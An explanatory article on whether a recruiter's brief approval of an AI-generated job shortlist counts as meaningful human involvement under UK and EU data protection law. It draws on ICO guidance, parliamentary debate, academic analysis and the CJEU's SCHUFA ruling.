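# Whether quick human approval of an AI-generated shortlist is meaningful human review

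## How AI-generated shortlists are made and why the law asks who decided

An AI-generated shortlist is a set of job applicants that software has picked for the next stage of hiring, usually by scoring everyone who applied and keeping the top scorers. Before sending interview invitations, employers generally ask a person to look at the list, which can take a few seconds or an afternoon. In the United Kingdom and the European Union, data protection law has special rules for important decisions that software makes on its own. Those rules do not apply if a person really took the decision, so it matters to both employers and applicants whether a quick approval counts as taking it.

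People usually call this arrangement a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act before the system's output takes effect. The term covers both a manager who reads every application twice and one who clicks "approve" without scrolling, so it doesn't show how good the review is.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, has made automated recruitment one of its priorities. Its *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) cites an Institute of Student Employers survey in which 70% of employers expected to use more AI and automation in hiring over the next five years. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, part of a March 2026 report, employers use the tools mainly for jobs that attract large numbers of applicants and for graduate or early-career posts, where CVs have little on them.

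### From application to score

Some filtering happens before any scoring. Many application forms open with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK, and the system rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not count this as a decision in the legal sense, because the software applies a fixed rule and evaluates nothing about the person.

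The next step does involve evaluation. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), an overview of hiring software, describes CV screening systems built on versions of BERT, a language model that converts text into numbers reflecting its meaning. The system extracts skills, job titles and dates from each CV, then scores how well they match the job. It ranks the applicants by score, and a cut-off turns the ranking into a shortlist. There may be two cut-offs. In a case from the ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, the tool emails a scripted rejection to everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest, and hiring managers then offer interviews from the top down.

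Dayforce's *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* (2025), a help page for a commercial HR system, explains how such a number can be produced. The software matches keywords in the application against the job description and compares the applicant's years of experience with those of past candidates. It also learns from the employer's own recruiters, using candidates they moved forward as positive examples and candidates they declined before interview as negative ones. This learning typically starts once a job has 20 of each. The grade is therefore partly a prediction of what the firm's recruiters would have done anyway. A recruiter who approves the top-graded candidates without much thought is presumably also supplying examples for later grades.

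Other tools score how people behave in a test. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), an audit of the companies that make these products, lists games, psychometric assessments and transcripts of video interviews among the inputs. The recruiter chooses and weights the traits that suit the role, such as adaptability or resourcefulness, and the software calculates a "fit" score. Under data protection law, this is profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their suitability for a job.

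Large language models have added another kind of input. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) studied a platform on which a model interviews each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, adapts its follow-up questions to the answers, and rates each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". The recruiter gets those ratings, an overall score from 0 to 100 and, in one of the two experiments, a pass label. The label required at least a mid-level rating in three technical skills and in soft skills, two years of relevant experience, and a score of 70% on the automated check for cheating. About 6,400 people finished the interview, and 287 got the label.

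Recruiters often see the result as a letter or a colour. Workday's *Concept* (2023), a help page for the company's HiredScore product, sets out grades from A, for a candidate who meets or exceeds the basic requirements, to D, for one who doesn't meet them. Other tools show red, amber or green. These labels leave out a lot of information, and Workday warns that a C or D candidate may be a great fit. In its example, an engineering post asks for a master's degree and ten years' experience, but the recruiter prefers a C candidate with a bachelor's degree and eight years of more relevant work.

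The scores behind a shortlist can also be less precise than they look. In one of Aka and colleagues' experiments, each group had 35 interview places but more than 35 applicants with a perfect CV score, so the score alone could not have determined the shortlist. Privacy International, a campaigning charity, tested two recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* and found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. As a partial remedy, *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) proposes flagging the candidates whose rank is least reliable so that a person can look at them again.

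The scores still have some value. In the smaller of the two experiments by Aka and colleagues, recruiters shortlisted 140 candidates, and hiring managers interviewed the 108 who turned up, without knowing how each had reached the list. If no-shows count as failures, 46% of the candidates picked by recruiters who had seen the AI interview report passed, compared with 29% of those picked from CVs and CV scores. The difference of 17.5 points has a large standard error (8.5 points), and the jobs were all junior technical ones, but it is reasonable for a recruiter to give such a report some weight.

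### What the recruiter sees and clicks

Recruiters typically see a table of applicants with a column for the grade. According to Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* (2025), they can filter the table by grade, click on a grade to open a "report card" explaining it, and change grades that seem wrong, one candidate at a time. Workday suggests sorting the column to put the most qualified applicants first and calls screening by grade the most efficient method.

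Rejecting people takes less work. Queen Mary University of London's *Shortlisting Bulk Actions Updates User guide* explains how staff can select a batch of applications and fill in one decision form, which the system attaches to all of them. If the decision is "Decline", the system changes each applicant's status and sends the rejection email automatically. Trakstar's *Can I reject more than one candidate at a time?* describes a similar process, in which the recruiter filters the list, ticks a box, extends the selection beyond the twenty names on screen and rejects everyone selected. These are ordinary features of recruitment software, and neither page mentions AI scores. But if recruiters first filtered applicants by an AI-generated grade, they could reject several hundred people without opening a single application.

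Giving recruiters more material does not guarantee that they will read more, either. The platform that Aka and colleagues studied gave recruiters a link to the video and full transcript of every AI interview, but recruiters mostly did not use it.

### The example: 1,000 applicants and ten minutes

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. A tool scores them all and shortlists 50. A recruiter looks through the list for ten minutes and approves it. The other 950 get a rejection email.

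Ten minutes allows an average of twelve seconds for each name on the list and no time for the 950 left off it. The recruiter may have read some CVs or only the scores, and may or may not have had the authority to remove a name or add one from the 950.

The ICO describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places, which is modest by current standards. In the larger of the two experiments by Aka and colleagues, 34,493 people applied for one junior engineering post.

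### Why it matters who decided

UK law treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it. The ICO's draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) uses automated decision-making, or ADM, as shorthand for solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An employer has to work out whether its system makes a decision about someone, whether that decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. The special rules apply only if all three answers are yes.

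For a shortlist, the first two are seldom in doubt. Under the ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, decisions to shortlist or reject a candidate have significant effects of this kind. The third depends, in the example, on whether the recruiter's ten-minute review was meaningful, which in the UK requires among other things that the reviewer could really influence the outcome. If it was, the tool counts as "decision support" and only general data protection rules apply. If it was not, the 950 are entitled to extra safeguards, including a chance to contest the result and have a person look again, even though the software, the list and the emails are the same.

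In those ten minutes, a reviewer may rubber-stamp the shortlist, which means approving a system's output without considering whether it is right. The reviewer may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion without enough checking or to miss what the system does not flag. The two overlap, but a reviewer who avoids rubber-stamping can still show automation bias. For example, someone who reads all fifty CVs may judge them too generously because each has a green label beside it. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments.

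### From the 1978 French law to the GDPR

The rule predates this software and goes back to the French data protection law of January 1978, whose final text is in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Under Article 2, no court may base a decision that appraises someone's conduct on an automated profile of that person. Public bodies and private parties may use such a profile, but not as the *sole* basis (*seul fondement*) of such a decision. Employers fell under this looser limit, and the argument over quick approvals is largely about the word "sole". Article 3 added a right to know and dispute the data and reasoning behind the result.

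Few countries copied the French. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), an early legal analysis, names only Spain and Portugal before the European Union adopted the idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. That article gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or significant effects based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects", with performance at work as the first example. Governments could implement it in different ways. Belgium banned such decisions outright, while Norway left it to each person to object.

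The European Commission's reasons, which Bygrave quotes from the drafting papers, apply to shortlists. In 1990 the Commission worried that people would lose any influence over institutions that judged them by their "data shadow" alone. Two years later it also worried that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a computer's result, which has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character". That is a fair description of automation bias. The Commission used hiring as its example, objecting to an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely on a computerised psychological evaluation or ranks applicants purely on a personality test.

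The word "solely" was difficult to interpret from the start. On a strict reading, hardly any decision would qualify, since people write the programs. Bygrave rejected that reading because it would have left the article with no practical effect. He proposed instead that a decision is solely automated when nobody actively exercises real influence on its outcome, even if it is formally issued in a person's name. That definition already covers rubber-stamping. He was not optimistic about the article as a whole, which he compared to a house of cards because the right applied only if several conditions were all met.

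Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, kept the rule, including the word "solely". As the ICO's *Introduction* to its 2026 report explains, the article prohibited solely automated significant decisions except where a contract made them necessary, the law authorised them, or the person had given explicit consent. The UK rewrote the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026 and permits most such decisions if safeguards are in place.

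### Whether the recruiter chose or only confirmed

Employers mostly say that a person makes the choice. Those who spoke to the regulator, the ICO, for *Meaningful human involvement* said they required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. On this view, the manager decides with advice from the software, much as they might with advice from a junior colleague who had sorted the applications. Employers can also fairly point out that nobody reads thousands of applications closely. Aka and colleagues accept that recruiters facing as many applications as those in their study cannot avoid shortcuts, including the recruiters who never saw an AI interview report.

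Critics answer that a person who approves every shortlist is only confirming choices already made. The ICO largely agreed. It frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers and psychologists help to configure the tools, but the ICO gave this little weight because they do so long before any particular person applies. In a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals that the ICO cites, 37% automated rejections entirely.

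The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025 and judged that 16 were probably making solely automated decisions, though most of the 37 thought the rules were unlikely to cover them. This is not a rate for employers in general, because the ICO had picked firms that looked likely to be using such tools. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's summary of the exercise, also describes it as voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation. The exercise does show that an employer and a regulator can look at the same procedure and disagree about who took the decision.

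## What counts as meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which inserted the article, does not define "meaningful". The ICO gives the fullest explanation in draft guidance published on 31 March 2026, which it had not finalised by mid-November.

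### Articles 22A and 22D

The human involvement has to be in "the taking of the decision", so setting up the software months earlier or hearing a complaint afterwards probably doesn't count. A chance to step in is probably not enough either. In the same section of the Act, Parliament gave the intelligence services a looser test, which they pass if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" the decision. Any recruiter with an "approve" button has that opportunity. Judges usually assume that Parliament means different things when it uses different words, so an employer should have to show more than that the recruiter had such a button.

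Article 22A also requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not specify whether heavier profiling counts for or against a finding of meaningful involvement. The ICO treats heavy profiling as a reason to look more closely, because profiles are often complex and reviewers find them hard to explain or challenge. In the 1,000-applicant example, the decision rests almost entirely on profiling, because only the score separates the 50 from the 950 unless the recruiter changes something.

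Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations stating that particular kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations. A government could use this power to declare that bulk approval of shortlists does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

If an employer's review turns out to be rubber-stamping, the employer has extra duties, and the decision may be unlawful if it uses special category data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Article 22B still bans solely automated significant decisions that use such data, unless the person has explicitly consented or a narrow public-interest condition applies.

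### Attempts to write a fuller definition

The government thought the word "meaningful" would itself rule out token involvement. The minister told the House of Lords at second reading that the old Article 22 was unclear and had led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement", according to the official record reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*. Under the bill, the minister said, involvement "must be meaningful or else it does not count".

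Some peers wanted the law to do more than require that human involvement be "meaningful". Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2024) records Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, speaking in committee on 16 December 2024 for Amendment 114, which would have stopped organisations from escaping the rules by adding "trivial human elements" to an automated process. She called the amendment very simple and thought it should be uncontroversial. In the same debate, the Labour peer Lord Knight said that human oversight is not meaningful if algorithms are managing the humans. His point would cover, for example, a recruiter whose software sets a target of 300 applications an hour.

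The later Amendment 28 would instead have extended the rules to "predominantly" automated decisions. The minister, Baroness Jones, had argued that such decisions involve meaningful human oversight by their nature. A speaker quoted by Parallel Parliament replied that this was open to dispute when the bill did not clearly define such involvement. This is a good reply, because if software ranks 1,000 people and a person clicks once, the decision is predominantly automated, but it still has to be decided whether the click is meaningful. But the amendment would also have covered recruiters who consider each case carefully and give a lot of weight to a score, and someone would have had to define "predominantly".

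The government preferred to leave the details to regulations so that ministers could respond to "constantly emerging technologies" and changing expectations in society, according to its statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, described the clause as one of the bill's more controversial elements and quoted a colleague's verdict that it "won't wash". The speaker on Amendment 28 worried that ministers would make significant policy with too little scrutiny. Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, not amend them.

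Neither amendment is in the Act. The job of explaining the word fell first to the regulator.

### The ICO's criteria and the ten-minute review

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of the draft guidance, lists five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
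- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The ICO calls the list non-exhaustive, so ticking all five is no guarantee.

The ICO's choice of verb also matters. The regulator uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In the draft, employers "must" make sure the involvement is active, make sure it comes before they apply the decision, and consider the role of profiling. The five criteria come under "should", so an employer who falls short on one of them may still be able to argue that the involvement was meaningful, but would need a good explanation.

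Timing is the easiest criterion to check. In the 1,000-applicant example, the recruiter's review is in time only if the rejection emails go out after the recruiter approves the list. If the software rejects low scorers immediately, as the ICO warns jobseekers it may, the review comes too late for the 950 rejected applicants. An appeal process may be valuable, but it doesn't make the original rejection a human decision. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software automatically decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO says this lacks meaningful human involvement.

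A recruiter's ability to influence the outcome depends partly on the software. Removing a name from the list probably takes one click. Adding one of the 950 is harder, because the recruiter first has to find that person, perhaps in a table filtered to show only the top grades. A recruiter who can remove names but not add them can influence the 950 only by making room for them.

A reviewer's authority depends on the employer. A recruiter whose manager has said "just take the top fifty" can technically change the shortlist but has no discretion to do so. Under the ICO's older recruitment guidance, a decision is solely automated if the reviewer has no power to overturn the recommendation, even if the reviewer has read all the information. An employer can easily grant this authority on paper by writing it into a job description without changing anything else.

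The law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *New ICO guidance on ADM*, notes that the draft emphasises the reviewer's own capacity more than before. Training on how to use the dashboard would not be enough. The recruiter in the example ought also to know, for instance, that a tool may give identical CVs different scores, as Privacy International found on two platforms, or that it may have learned from previous recruiters' choices. It is unclear how much reviewers must understand. Few recruiters could explain how a language model produced a particular rating, and the vendor may not be able to either. A sensible reading is that reviewers need to know enough to recognise when a score is likely to be wrong.

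The ten-minute review is most likely to fail the criterion of attention to the relevant data. A fit score summarises a CV, a test or an interview, so a recruiter who reads only the score has not considered the material behind it. Twelve seconds per person is very little time to consider that material for the 50 shortlisted candidates, and nobody considered it for the other 950. Giving each of those 950 one minute would have taken almost 16 hours.

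None of the five criteria sets a minimum time, though, and a proper review can be quick. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times. An HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful. That review might take two minutes, because the evidence is a short list of dates and times that anyone can understand. A score from a psychometric game or a 40-minute interview takes much longer to check. The duty to consider profiling is probably best understood to mean that a meaningful review takes more work the more a system's output depends on inference about a person.

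### Every decision, with a record

The ICO says reviewers should apply the criteria every time they make a decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

The ICO's position follows from Article 22A, which is about who took the decision, not how accurate the tool is. A reasonable objection is that this position can discourage a more informative kind of checking. Suppose the recruiter picks 95 of the 950 applications at random, reads them carefully and finds no mistakes. It would then be unlikely that the tool had wrongly rejected more than about 3% of the group, and the employer would learn more than from a glance at all 950. But no person would have decided on the other 855 applications. Employers can both check a random sample carefully and have a person decide on every application.

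Under the draft, employers also cannot count designing the system or typing in the data as meaningful human involvement. The ICO accepts that software using yes-or-no "kill questions" is just applying a human rule. An employer may also choose the cut-off of 50 itself, but a cut-off on scores only works after software has evaluated each person. The draft's example of a lettings platform is much closer to a shortlist. The platform analyses people's letting history, payments and behaviour, then allows or blocks the lease, and the ICO treats that as the system's own decision.

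Finally, the employer should keep a record of how the person was involved. A record of which applications the recruiter opened, what they changed and why would be more useful than a log entry such as "50 candidates approved, 10:14", which shows only that somebody clicked. Recording each time a reviewer overrode the system was already part of the older recruitment guidance.

### The recruitment study

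The ICO published its recruitment report on the same day as the draft guidance, after voluntary talks with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO acknowledges that the report does not name the employers or tools and does not cover outcomes. The report is therefore evidence of how these employers organised their reviews, but not of how many good applicants they turned away.

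Two cases in the report show the difference between meaningful involvement and rubber-stamping. In one, a tool gives the hiring manager each candidate's answers and an overall score of red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review all of the scores, but gives priority to the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections and that these are solely automated decisions.

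The ICO considers human involvement meaningful in the other case, where a tool analyses candidates' answers to interview questions and ranks them. A recruiter reviews all the scores and profiles, including the answers, and weighs the tool's recommendations. The recruiter can also consult other material, such as CVs, before making the final decision to progress or reject each candidate.

The manager in the first case and the recruiter have similar tools and information. The manager also had appropriate training, and nothing suggests that the manager lacked the authority to progress a red candidate. But the recruiter used the information for every candidate, and the manager did not. So the ICO looks at what reviewers do, and an employer can't rely on a policy that its managers ignore.

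The first case is easy to overstate because the manager glanced at candidates who were about to be rejected, not at the shortlist. The ICO contrasts these people with successful candidates in the same process, whose scores, profiles and answers a manager does weigh up. Law firms have gone further. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* says many employers will have assumed they are covered because someone "reviews a shortlist at some point", and that the ICO's findings suggest this is frequently wrong. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says that a reviewer who simply confirms the AI's shortlist, without the underlying data or the ability to challenge the outcome, does not meet the requirement. Both are fair readings of the criteria, but the language about shortlists comes from the law firms, not the ICO.

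The case suggests that the ten-minute review involved no meaningful human review of the 950, who did not even get a glance. It offers much less guidance on the 50, and it leaves many intermediate situations unresolved. The ICO doesn't discuss a manager who spends thirty seconds on each red candidate's answers, or explain the position of the amber candidates whom nobody reviewed. If the manager rejected those amber candidates on their colour alone, the rule about every decision suggests that their rejections were solely automated too.

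The ICO partly agrees with the objection that meaningful human involvement would make employers give up the time the software saves. It says these tools necessarily reduce human involvement, because their purpose is to save labour, and it found the tension most noticeable when employers were rejecting people. Under its approach, employers can either involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the safeguards in Article 22C.

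Openly automating rejections is a much more realistic choice for employers than it used to be. The older recruitment guidance describes an IT company that uses aptitude-test scores to eliminate half its applicants without a person considering their overall performance. The ICO called this unlawful unless the company could rely on one of three exceptions. Under the new law, the company can generally do this if it provides the safeguards and uses no special category data. An employer with thousands of applicants now has less reason to pretend that someone read every application, although it may still not want to tell people that software rejected them.

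### What employers report about their own checks

Survey figures look more reassuring than the recruitment study's findings. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's likely impact, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI. In that survey, 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight.

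The survey covered AI in general, and the ICO notes that not all AI processing includes solely automated decisions about people. For example, a firm that uses AI to draft marketing emails and reads them before sending can truthfully say that it checks outputs. The recruitment study covered high-volume hiring at hand-picked employers, so it was likely to find more problems.

The questions also differ. An employer that samples one application in twenty does check its outputs, but under the draft guidance the other nineteen decisions would have no human involvement. A survey respondent may also know the company's policy better than its practice. In the red, amber and green case, the employer could honestly have reported that its managers review every score, because it had trained them to do so. Some respondents will also want to give the answer that sounds responsible.

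Small changes in the question seem to produce very different figures. The 37% of HR and talent professionals who automated rejections entirely are hard to reconcile with the 2% having no oversight, unless the two groups were answering about different things. The impact assessment also cites a Bank of England survey in which 55% of financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those firms evidently used "automated decision-making" more loosely than the ICO does, to include many systems that keep a person involved.

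The ICO's documents do not quite agree on how common ADM is. In its impact assessment, the ICO reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, said they used ADM in 2024. It notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" and infer that true ADM is uncommon because many systems keep some human involvement. But in its recruitment report, the ICO found that employers were using this label for tools that, in its view, were making the decisions. The 1% is better read as the share of businesses that think they use ADM. The recruitment study is the better guide to shortlisting because the ICO looked at how employers' processes worked rather than simply accepting their descriptions, but it is too small and selective to supply a replacement figure.

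### How much weight the ICO's view carries

Only the Act is binding. The draft guidance is the regulator's interpretation and may still change. The ICO took comments on it from 31 March to 29 May 2026 and will use them to prepare the final version. The previous guidance is still available, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the regulator will withdraw it only once the update is final. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still lists delivering "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps. The ICO seems unlikely to change direction on rubber-stamping, because it says the Act only clarified a position it already held.

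The older recruitment guidance is a weaker authority. It was a draft that the ICO had consulted on but not finalised. It describes the law before February 2026, and the ICO has marked it as under review. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reported that the ICO planned to update it during 2026. Its advice on what reviewers should do remains useful, but employers shouldn't rely on its account of when solely automated decisions are lawful.

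A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making will come later. It will matter more than ordinary guidance because, as Rijo explains, the ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law. According to the website Shadow AI Watch, regulations (SI 2026/425) require the code, which will have to cover how human oversight should work in practice. On 8 October the ICO asked for evidence about AI agents by 20 November, with automated decision-making as one of the themes, and said the answers would inform the code.

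Enforcement over hiring has been light so far. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to the 16 employers it thought probably fell under the rules, and that they committed to act on its recommendations. *ICO Fines in 2026* (2026), by the IT company KBY Technologies, lists twelve fines on the regulator's enforcement page for the year as of 9 December, none of them about automated recruitment. Nine were for nuisance calls or texts, two concerned children's data and one followed a cyber attack.

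No court appears to have ruled on Article 22A yet. A judge would not have to follow the ICO, and could reasonably require more or less human involvement than it does. An employer might persuade a court that "meaningful" does not mean "thorough", and that an experienced recruiter who looks briefly at every score and sometimes overrules one has taken part in the decision. The employer could also point out that Parliament had the chance to define the term more strictly and did not. A rejected applicant might cite the duty to consider profiling, and argue that looking at a score is never enough unless the recruiter also looks at what produced it.

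## Which decision must be reviewed: candidates on the list and candidates left off

When the recruiter in the example approves the shortlist, the law could count one decision, 50 or 1,000, and that choice can decide the case regardless of how good the review was. If there was one decision, it got ten minutes of attention, which seems reasonable. If there were 50, each got twelve seconds, and a more careful recruiter could review them all properly in an afternoon. If there were 1,000, each got 0.6 seconds on average, and extra care over the 50 would not help, because the employer would still be rejecting 950 people whom nobody had looked at.

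Employers can reasonably argue that approving a shortlist is one decision. The recruiter clicks once, and with only 50 places, letting one person in keeps another out. But the UK GDPR test is whether a decision is significant "in relation to a data subject", meaning the individual whose data it is, so a click that affects 1,000 people looks more like 1,000 decisions made at once. The need to compare candidates also weakens the employers' argument, because a recruiter who has read only the 50 shortlisted applications can say that those candidates are good but not that they are better than the rest.

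An employer that sends rejection emails can't easily claim that it decided only to invite 50 people and decided nothing about the others. The ICO looks for meaningful human involvement in each decision, about each candidate, at each stage. By that approach, the example contains 1,000 decisions at the shortlisting stage and 50 more after the interviews. The ICO accepts that a manager who appoints or rejects people after meeting them face to face has made a human decision, even if software alone rejected everyone else at the shortlisting stage.

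### Evaluating a person or applying a rule

The ICO's draft guidance defines "decision" broadly as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. A score that a recruiter acts on later can fit that definition. But the draft excludes systems that only apply a rule a human has already set, so some rejections don't count as decisions by the software. In the draft's example, a business decides in advance which payment cards it takes. The system accepts or refuses each card, but the person who chose the cards made the decision.

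We can tell the two apart by asking whether the person who set the rule could have said in advance who would fail it. Someone who requires a licence knows that the rule excludes people without one, but someone who sets a cut-off at place 50 does not know whom it excludes until the software has evaluated everybody. A rule should also treat identical applications identically, which the two platforms tested by Privacy International did not always do.

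The line is less clear for simple tests. In its older recruitment guidance, the ICO treated the IT company's elimination of half the candidates on their multiple-choice scores as solely automated, even though counting correct answers, presumably against a key that people wrote, looks like applying a rule. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, the data protection authority in Saxony also found automated decision-making in a tool that would rank job applicants on criteria and weights fixed beforehand, with the ranking as the only basis for interview invitations. Fixing the criteria in advance evidently did not change that conclusion. An employer with a fixed pass mark on a basic test has a better argument than one that drops the bottom half, because at least the result does not depend on who else applied.

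### Binns and Veale on multi-stage profiling

In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale (2021) examined processes in which a person decides for some people and software decides for others. They argued that the old Article 22 was hard to apply to any process with several stages.

Binns distinguishes three roles for software in decision-making in a talk abstract published by CIPIL (2020), a law centre at Cambridge. In decision support, software advises a person who decides. In triage, it sorts cases, which can determine how much human attention each one gets. It can also consolidate human decisions, for example by combining three interviewers' marks into one. A tool that shows a recruiter 50 of 1,000 applications is performing triage, though employers tend to call their shortlisting tools decision support.

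When a process uses triage, it can include plenty of human input and still give none to a particular group. An employer might truthfully report that its staff spend 100 hours on every vacancy, even though they spend all of that time on the 50 shortlisted candidates. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who reviewed Binns and Veale's article for Jotwell, puts this first among the five complications it raises.

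The decision might be the score, the cut-off, the recruiter's click or the email. Which one counts largely determines whether the decision was solely automated, because a person was present at the click but not at the score.

It is also unclear which candidates are subject to a significant decision. The tool scores all 1,000 people, but only the 950 left off the list lose anything. If only actual effects count, the employer owes safeguards just to those it rejects, and it cannot know who they are until the scoring is over. If potential effects are enough, it owes safeguards to everyone. In its draft, the ICO takes the cautious view that an organisation should apply the safeguards to all of its decisions if it cannot confidently identify who will be significantly affected.

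An interviewer may be thorough and fair but still unable to hire applicant 51, because an automated stage has already excluded that applicant. A regulator who concentrates on the last step, because a human is involved there, may overlook the earlier step that removed 95% of the applicants.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could find an interpretation that was clear, fair and consistent for many realistic cases. The talk abstract adds that the difficulties would remain even with a complete definition of meaningful human input. UK experience so far supports this. Parliament has since put "meaningful human involvement" into the statute, which still does not say how many decisions a shortlist contains, though the ICO's candidate-by-candidate approach is at least clear.

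*When is a decision automated?*, an article on automation in public decisions, quotes the Home Office's response to a legal challenge over its visa streaming tool, which it said was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The department agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before the case reached a hearing, so no judge ruled on the argument. The argument would be weaker for a shortlist in any case, because an allocated visa application presumably still went to an official, whereas the 950 applications left off the shortlist go to nobody.

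### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has considered which step in a lending process counts as the decision. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-634/21, concerns SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

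The data protection commissioner for Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision, given that lenders drew strongly on it.

The CJEU held that establishing a credit score is itself the decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants a loan. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, and SCHUFA calculated it automatically. The score also affected people significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

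The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score to her either, since banks generally do not know how it works.

The ruling does not make every score a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that it was unclear whether a SCHUFA score counted, and that the CJEU settled the point by relying on the German court's description of how lenders used it. Making the answer depend on how lenders use the score also helps with an objection that Davis and Schwemer (2023) discussed in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, a few months before the judgment. They wanted "decision" to include recommendations, because otherwise an organisation could avoid the rules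 by adding a person whose involvement made no difference. They acknowledged the objection that this makes the word "solely" redundant, because if every recommendation is a decision, no later human review can take a process outside the article. Under the CJEU's approach, if a lender properly weighs the score against other evidence, its supplier may still fall outside the rule.

### Whether a candidate score is like a credit score

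Much of the reasoning also applies to hiring. A fit score is also a prediction from personal data, and the CJEU cited the GDPR's example of "e-recruiting practices" without human intervention. The score matters even more in the 1,000-applicant example than it did at the banks, because the employer rejects all low scorers rather than almost all of them.

Hiring often involves a different relationship between the parties, though. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection because SCHUFA could explain the score but the bank dealt with the customer. An employer may hire a vendor to score applicants on its instructions, and the ICO's older guidance accepts that such a vendor can be a "processor", which handles data for someone else. The employer is then responsible for both the score and the recruiter's approval, and rejected applicants can ask it for an explanation. A court could therefore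 ask whether that approval was meaningful without treating the score as a separate decision.

That limits how much the judgment adds, but probably does not confine it to three-party cases. The CJEU first interpreted "decision" from its wording, then used the gap as support. The judgment would matter most for a vendor that scores candidates on its own account and sells the results to many employers. The law firm Bristows' note *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) says the ruling extends Article 22 to service providers that generate scores.

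An employer could also point out, correctly, that the score doesn't decide who is invited until somebody sets a cut-off, because candidates compete for places. Unlike a bank, which can lend to everyone with a good credit score, a recruiter with 50 interview slots cannot invite everyone with a good fit score. A score of 78 out of 100 might be enough in March and too low in September. Once the cut-off is set, however, the score determines whether each candidate is above or below it.

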